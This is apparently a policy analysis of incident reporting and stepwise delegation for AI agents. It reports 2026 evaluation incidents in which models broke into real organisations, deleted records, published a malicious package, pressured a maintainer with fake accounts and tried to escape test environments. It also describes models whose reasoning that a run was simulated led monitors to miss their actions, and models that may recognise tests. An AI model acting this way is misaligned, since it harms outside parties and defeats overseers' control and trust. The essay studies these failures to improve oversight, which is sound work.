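Its autonomy labels still improve on most incident data because they describe the independence an agent exercised during the event, rather than the highest level it could reach or the level its maker advertises. With data on how much agents are used at each level, the labels could eventually support a comparison of incident rates across levels.

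The registry often lacks the facts needed to decide whether to give an agent more freedom. Kumar and colleagues could not establish the agent's level of tool access for any of the 487 records. For 390 records, the sources did not report whether a safeguard had worked, and too few sources reported whether the action was reversible. The collection also partly reflects who publishes most. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 agent records, and removing them raises the share with harm from 24 to 31 per cent. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how they select and label incidents.

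The registry is more useful for showing what safety tests leave out. It contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of them harmful, including unrequested posts and deleted data. InjecAgent, a widely used test of agents' security, has 1,054 cases, all of which involve an attacker's hidden instructions. An agent could pass them all and still delete a database without being attacked. Like the FDA's device reports, the registry cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, but it can reveal kinds of failure that testers should look for.

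### GovAI's recommendations and the objections

GovAI wants legislators in the US states and the EU to make seven changes:

1. Require reports of near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and use inside the company.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to identify which agent took an action.
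5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two changes would bring the law closer to federal practices. They might not have been enough for California's law to cover the Hugging Face incident, because a near miss under a law about deaths would still have to nearly kill someone. Legislators would also have to lower the threshold, for example by adopting the definition of a control incident. The fourth change would help outsiders such as police, who cannot report a false tip as an AI incident if they think a person sent it.

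Companies will probably worry most about legal exposure. In a candid report, a company discloses what failed, when it found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to somebody trying to prevent the next incident. Aviation's confidential reporting system addresses this problem by protecting pilots from some penalties, but it covers only individuals and excludes accidents. Giving an AI company similar protection could leave injured people without evidence against it. A narrower protection would keep the report itself out of lawsuits but leave the underlying logs available to courts, so the company could still be held liable for the harm.

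Secrecy is hard to avoid because a full report may contain users' private messages, trade secrets or a weakness that attackers could exploit before anyone fixes it. California therefore keeps individual reports from the public, but other developers are unlikely to learn what to change from its yearly anonymised summary. Slides from a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), treat formal reports to a government and the continuous exchange of safety knowledge as separate activities. Keeping them separate would help because regulators could receive the full report, other developers could receive the technical lesson, and the public could receive a shorter description once the weakness is fixed.

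Independent investigators could see the confidential material too, but people disagree about who should investigate. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms know how to reconstruct a break-in but may know less about why a model attempted one, so a serious case probably needs both kinds of investigator.

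Near misses could also overwhelm the people who read the reports. Suppose a company's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and a safeguard blocks a forbidden action in one of every 10,000. The company would have 1,000 near misses a day, or 365,000 a year, more than three times as many reports as NASA receives from all of American aviation. Singer and colleagues list how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make in implementing its law, and NIST, NSA and CISA leave severity scores to future work. A monthly count of routine blocks, reported with the number of tasks, would be enough and would also supply the exposure figure that the registry lacks. Companies could save detailed reports for cases where only one safeguard remained or an agent found a new way around a limit.

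None of this applies to agents outside the large laboratories. Whether a state law covers a developer depends partly on the computing power used to train a model or on the company's revenue. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds are a poor measure of an agent's risk, which depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Once somebody downloads a model, its developer usually cannot see what happens to it, so requiring the developer to report incidents would produce no report.

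Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are often imperfect but consider them necessary, and want governments to be able to change both what a threshold measures and where it is set. Thresholds do spare small firms investigations they cannot afford. Matias and Zhang would instead spread reporting across everyone who supplies or deploys an agent, and make it less burdensome. American hospitals already have similar reporting duties, separate from those of the device manufacturer. A business using an agent could report the model version, the tools it had connected and what went wrong, and leave the deeper analysis to others.

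It is not yet clear how developers, deployers and users would divide responsibility for incident reporting. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced in November the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 attendees, lists clarifying their responsibilities as future work. If a model is openly downloadable, its developer may have no logs, and the business that has them may not know that anyone wants a report.

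## Where stepwise delegation fails for general-purpose agents

Better incident reports help people decide whether to give an agent more freedom only if its record so far is a good guide to what it will do next. In surgery, driving and aviation, this depends on seven conditions, though no field meets all of them perfectly:

- The machine works in a bounded operating domain, so its record covers the situations it will meet.
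- The system stays the same long enough to build up a record.
- People notice failures and can trace them to a cause.
- The first failures are small enough to afford.
- A person can take over.
- The system behaves in use as it did in tests.
- A fault does not strike every copy at once.

General-purpose agents strain all seven. The most detailed evidence comes from 2026 security tests in which agents attacked real people and companies.

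### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. A longer assessment by Anthropic in September added a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that stop Anthropic's released models from hacking.

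| Model | What it did | How it treated the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's live database | Mostly called them a simulation |
| Internal research model | Got into an unrelated outside system | Checked whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a copy, and stopped when it recognised the mistake |
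| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Assumed they were part of the exercise |

Anthropic believes the 15 systems all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. The public repository removed the package within an hour.

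The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident that month, but it had deliberately given the models internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the maintainer refused and that AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

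Willison found the attacks unsurprising because AISI had left the internet open and turned the safeguards off, which is a fair criticism of the test. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the agent to attack anything. But agents don't cross boundaries only in hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to leave its test environment in about 60 per cent of runs on simulated software and data engineering tasks that it could not finish without leaving.

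The incidents are evidence about whether people can set limits for an agent, notice when it crosses them, and learn from what happened. They don't show how often agents do serious harm in everyday work.

### Limits that exist only in words

In Anthropic's tests, a false sentence in the instructions defined the operating domain, and the instructions did not list which systems the model could attack. AISI had not told its models to avoid the internet either, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Once a model reached the internet, it had to work out for itself whether it was still inside the exercise.

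Mythos 5 did this badly. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement about roughly 1 per cent of them. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In reruns, stronger evidence made Mythos 5 more likely to write that the internet might be real but hardly changed its actions. An explicit statement that the target was a live public system did stop it from publishing the package by its original route.

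AISI got similar results when it replayed its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task just before the attack, with every outside system simulated. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work so far. The researchers inserted into the agent's summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

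With about four additions, Mythos 5, when asked, usually answered that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs, or 12 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent. Of the seven models they compared in this way, all but Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked after acknowledging that an attack would do real harm.

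Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction in a summary may influence an agent less than one from the user, but a user's instruction also loses influence as the agent continues working. In reruns, Anthropic inserted a user reminder to leave all other systems alone. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three steps earlier. Instructions alone are therefore a weak way to enforce an agent's operating domain.

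### How long a safety record lasts

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails severely in fewer than one task in 100,000. The formula for failure-free miles also works for tasks:

tasks needed = ln 20 / failure rate ≈ 3.0 × 100,000 = 300,000

One severe failure along the way raises the requirement to about 474,000 tasks, and two raise it to about 630,000. Even this target is not very strict, because agents that carry out a million tasks a day could meet it and still average nearly ten severe failures a day.

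Developers release successors to leading models quickly. Anthropic was testing an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. By late October, AISI had published results for Opus 5.5, and versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5 had come out in between, which is roughly one new version every ten weeks. A business whose agent does 200 tasks a day would need about four years to reach 300,000 tasks, and at that rate its supplier would have released about 20 new versions by then. A developer that pools a million tasks a day from all its customers would reach 300,000 in about seven hours.

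Large developers can therefore count enough tasks, but they also need to know that none of the tasks failed. If a person spent two minutes checking each one, 300,000 tasks would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of one employee's time. Automatic checks are faster but miss some failures. If they catch half of all severe failures, a record with no detected failures has to cover 600,000 tasks to provide the same evidence. If they catch one in ten, it has to cover 3 million.

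An agent's record also predicts its future failure rate only if its past tasks resemble the ones that come next. Suppose an agent meets an impossible task, along with a way to reach real systems, once in 10,000 tasks, and does serious harm in a tenth of those cases. Its severe-failure rate is one in 100,000. If a company moves the same agent to work where such situations arise once in 100 tasks, the rate rises to one in 1,000, and the record understates it by a factor of 100. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions in its tests occur in real use.

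### Does the evidence carry over?

Ten weeks would matter less if each new version behaved much like the last, because records could then accumulate across versions. The table shows results from two sets of simulated security exercises. AISI counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity.

| Model | Attempted delivery (AISI) | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
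|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |

The rate rose across OpenAI's three GPT models and fell in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5. Someone who had approved GPT-6 Astra because of GPT-5.5's clean result would have been badly wrong.

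When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles in their written reasoning, while the other models mostly wrote that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. A clean record may therefore mean only that the agent wasn't capable enough to do the damage. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why the rate rose with capability. Before counting an old version's record in favour of a new one, a regulator would need to know whether the old version held back for reasons that would still apply to a more capable agent.

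Small changes in training can matter too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable. It now considers the decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

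Evidence about barriers outside the model carries over better to a new model. A network block that has held for a year stays the same when the model changes, though the new model may be better at getting round it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Even a barrier that has held so far therefore needs fresh tests when a much stronger model arrives.

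### When the agent may know it is being tested

A bone-milling robot cuts the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. Volkswagen's diesel engines did run differently during emissions tests, but only because engineers had deliberately programmed them to recognise the tests. An AI model can pick up signs of a test without anyone intending it.

In just 2 per cent of AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often, so their lower attack rates could mean that they are better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. A test can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might be more careful on the real internet.

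Measured failure rates also depend on how the test is designed. AISI found that Opus 5 attempted an attack in 1 per cent of runs, while Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions in 31 per cent. Part of the gap arises because the two counted different things. Anthropic also warns that its figures are probably too high, because the program that ran its exercises tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure could be used as a failure rate in an approval decision.

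Anthropic's own pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real. In separate tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that neither Opus 4.7 nor Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, attempted to do so unprompted. It called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised a test.

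### Noticing failures and stepping in

After OpenAI disclosed its own incident in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the complete records of what its models had written and done. This first search missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for outside investigators. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further cases as serious.

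The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search of this size. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says AISI noticed its own incident sooner, from unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Ordinary network monitoring of this kind takes far fewer resources than reading transcripts, but it works only if an agent's failure produces unusual traffic.

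Anthropic had more trouble tracing the cause of the incidents than finding them. In July, it treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it regretted relying so heavily on those statements and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. It looked for a root cause of the biased reasoning in the models' training but did not find a definitive one.

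The same reasoning can mislead automatic monitors. One Anthropic monitor, which reviews transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half. Monitors that judge actions without the agent's explanation may therefore be safer in cases like this, but the monitor in the internal model's incident relied on that model writing about the harm it had caused.

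A person had far more time to take over here than a driver has. Mythos 5 settled on its plan within about 70 actions and published the package some 1,300 actions later, so a supervisor who read the plan could have stopped it long before anyone was affected. But the runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, far longer than people can watch a screen attentively, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had ended.

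An agent that stops to ask for help is safer only if someone is there to answer. The Opus 4.6 version had no fallback. It tried to abandon the task when it found that its target was unreachable, and tried seven more times later, but the run continued.

### Wide reach and identical copies

Robodoc's first human trial put only ten people at risk, and they knew they were taking part. With an agent, the possible harm depends on what it can access rather than on the number of trials. Anthropic's four incidents involved only seven runs, and the people affected had not agreed to take part. The damage stayed limited partly because of other people's defences: the repository removed the package and the maintainer refused the code. But Opus 4.7 did delete a company's records.

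Copies of a model can also make the same mistake, as when Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. This weakens the calculation of 300,000 tasks, which assumes that failures are independent. Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each do one task a day. If they fail independently, a month's work provides 300,000 trials. But if a shared trigger, such as a faulty update, could make them all fail on the same day, the month provides only 30 trials of that risk. A month without failure would then show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the daily chance of such a failure is below about 10 per cent.

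Releasing each update to a small share of users first would expose many shared faults while few people are affected. It would not help when something triggers a fault for everyone at once, such as a change to a website that all the agents use. Different models can also be exposed to the same weakness in their environment. For example, the same outside partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents.

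### What agents make easier

Agents also have advantages over robots and cars. The first is that a company can build a bounded domain for them. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. It now expects outside testers to block internet access by default, verify the block before every evaluation, state which targets and actions are allowed, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. Instructions should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the prohibition still applies if someone has left a connection open and made the second statement false.

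Businesses can also restrict what an agent is able to do. An agent that can only read invoices and write to one database table has a narrower domain than most surgical robots, even if its underlying model could do almost anything. Zheng and colleagues expect most real uses to stay at levels where the agent acts only on request, gives advice, or works under supervision. These restrictions make an agent less general, but many jobs do not need a general agent.

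People can also withdraw permission quickly. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It restarted them with a check that, when a model tries to escape the test environment, blocks the attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Waymo and Cruise lost permissions quickly too. But if an agent runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can change what every copy may do through one central setting, so a correction can reach every copy that has the fault.

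Transcripts are a third advantage. Anthropic found the January incident late, but was able to find it because it had kept the transcript. A hospital that wanted to know whether a surgical robot had nearly injured someone seven months earlier would usually have no comparable record to search. The system that stores transcripts can also count tasks, which gives a measure of exposure.

Investigators can replay an AI incident with the same model, which they cannot do with a car crash and its driver. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran that moment many times, the model backed off in only about 5.5 per cent of reruns, so the good outcome was largely luck. Replaying a single near miss can thus give a rough estimate of how often the model would stop, and investigators can change one fact at a time to see what would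 have prevented the harm.

Incident reports can also show which safeguards would have worked. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour. The automatic check in Claude Code would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the internal model's, probably because its run closely resembled a normal exercise.

Replays are limited because they simulate the outside world, and the model may detect this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay for that reason. If a different model takes over halfway, it also continues from actions it did not take, so the result may not show what it would have done from the start.

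These advantages make stepwise delegation workable where one organisation controls the agent, its tools and its records. They help much less when an individual runs an agent at home with full browser access, because there may be nobody else who has the transcripts or can switch the agent off.

### Alternatives to levels

Autonomy levels would have added little in these incidents. Most scales would have put the agents near the top because they worked for hours without supervision, but an agent at the same level on a properly sealed network could not have harmed outsiders. Three other bases for approval address the conditions that failed more directly.

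A regulator could require more evidence before approving agents whose failures would do more harm, as aviation authorities do with aircraft systems. An agent that drafts letters would need little evidence, one that pays suppliers more, and one that controls a chemical plant a great deal. This would mainly address the problem of early failures that are too harmful to accept, because nobody could begin by using an agent where its first mistake might be disastrous.

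Stepwise delegation depends on a correct list of what the agent can affect. An assessor who believed the instructions in Anthropic's tests would have put the tests in the lowest hazard class, because a practice network has no real users. Boeing's hazard assessment of MCAS failed similarly when it no longer matched the real system. An assessor should therefore ask what would happen if the main barrier failed, and set the required evidence based on the answer.

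Under approval by permission and tool, each approval would instead list the data an agent may read, the tools it may use and the amounts it may spend. Software outside the model would have to enforce these limits. This would give the agent a bounded domain. It would also reduce the need for a quick human takeover, because the software can refuse an action immediately, and make frequent new versions less of a problem, because the limits stay the same when the model changes.

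Stepwise delegation works best with specific tools. Permission to use a web browser can let an agent do nearly anything a person can do online, and tools that are harmless individually may become dangerous in combination. The software that enforces the permissions also needs testing. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have each model try to escape the test environment under close supervision before the real test begins.

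The third option is to approve the company responsible for the agent, roughly as Britain's law does for self-driving cars. The company would have to show that it can test each version, release it in stages, monitor it in use, search its records and stop every copy. Approval would rest on a testing process that outlasts any one model, which solves the problem of short-lived safety records. The company would also have a duty to notice and trace failures, and staged release would limit how many copies a shared fault can affect.

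This approach is weak because a regulator would be trusting the company's judgement. Anthropic has more staff and data for this work than most companies, and it still released the worse version of Mythos 5. Outside investigators would partly address this problem. Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks to examine the four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. Smaller companies could not search hundreds of millions of transcripts, but they have fewer to search, and they could buy monitoring from a specialist or from the model's developer.

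None of the three makes behaviour in tests a reliable guide to behaviour in use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking a real person. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model may have recognised the test. A regulator who follows both rules will find it easier to justify restricting an agent than giving it more freedom, and will need evidence from limited, monitored use before extending its permissions.
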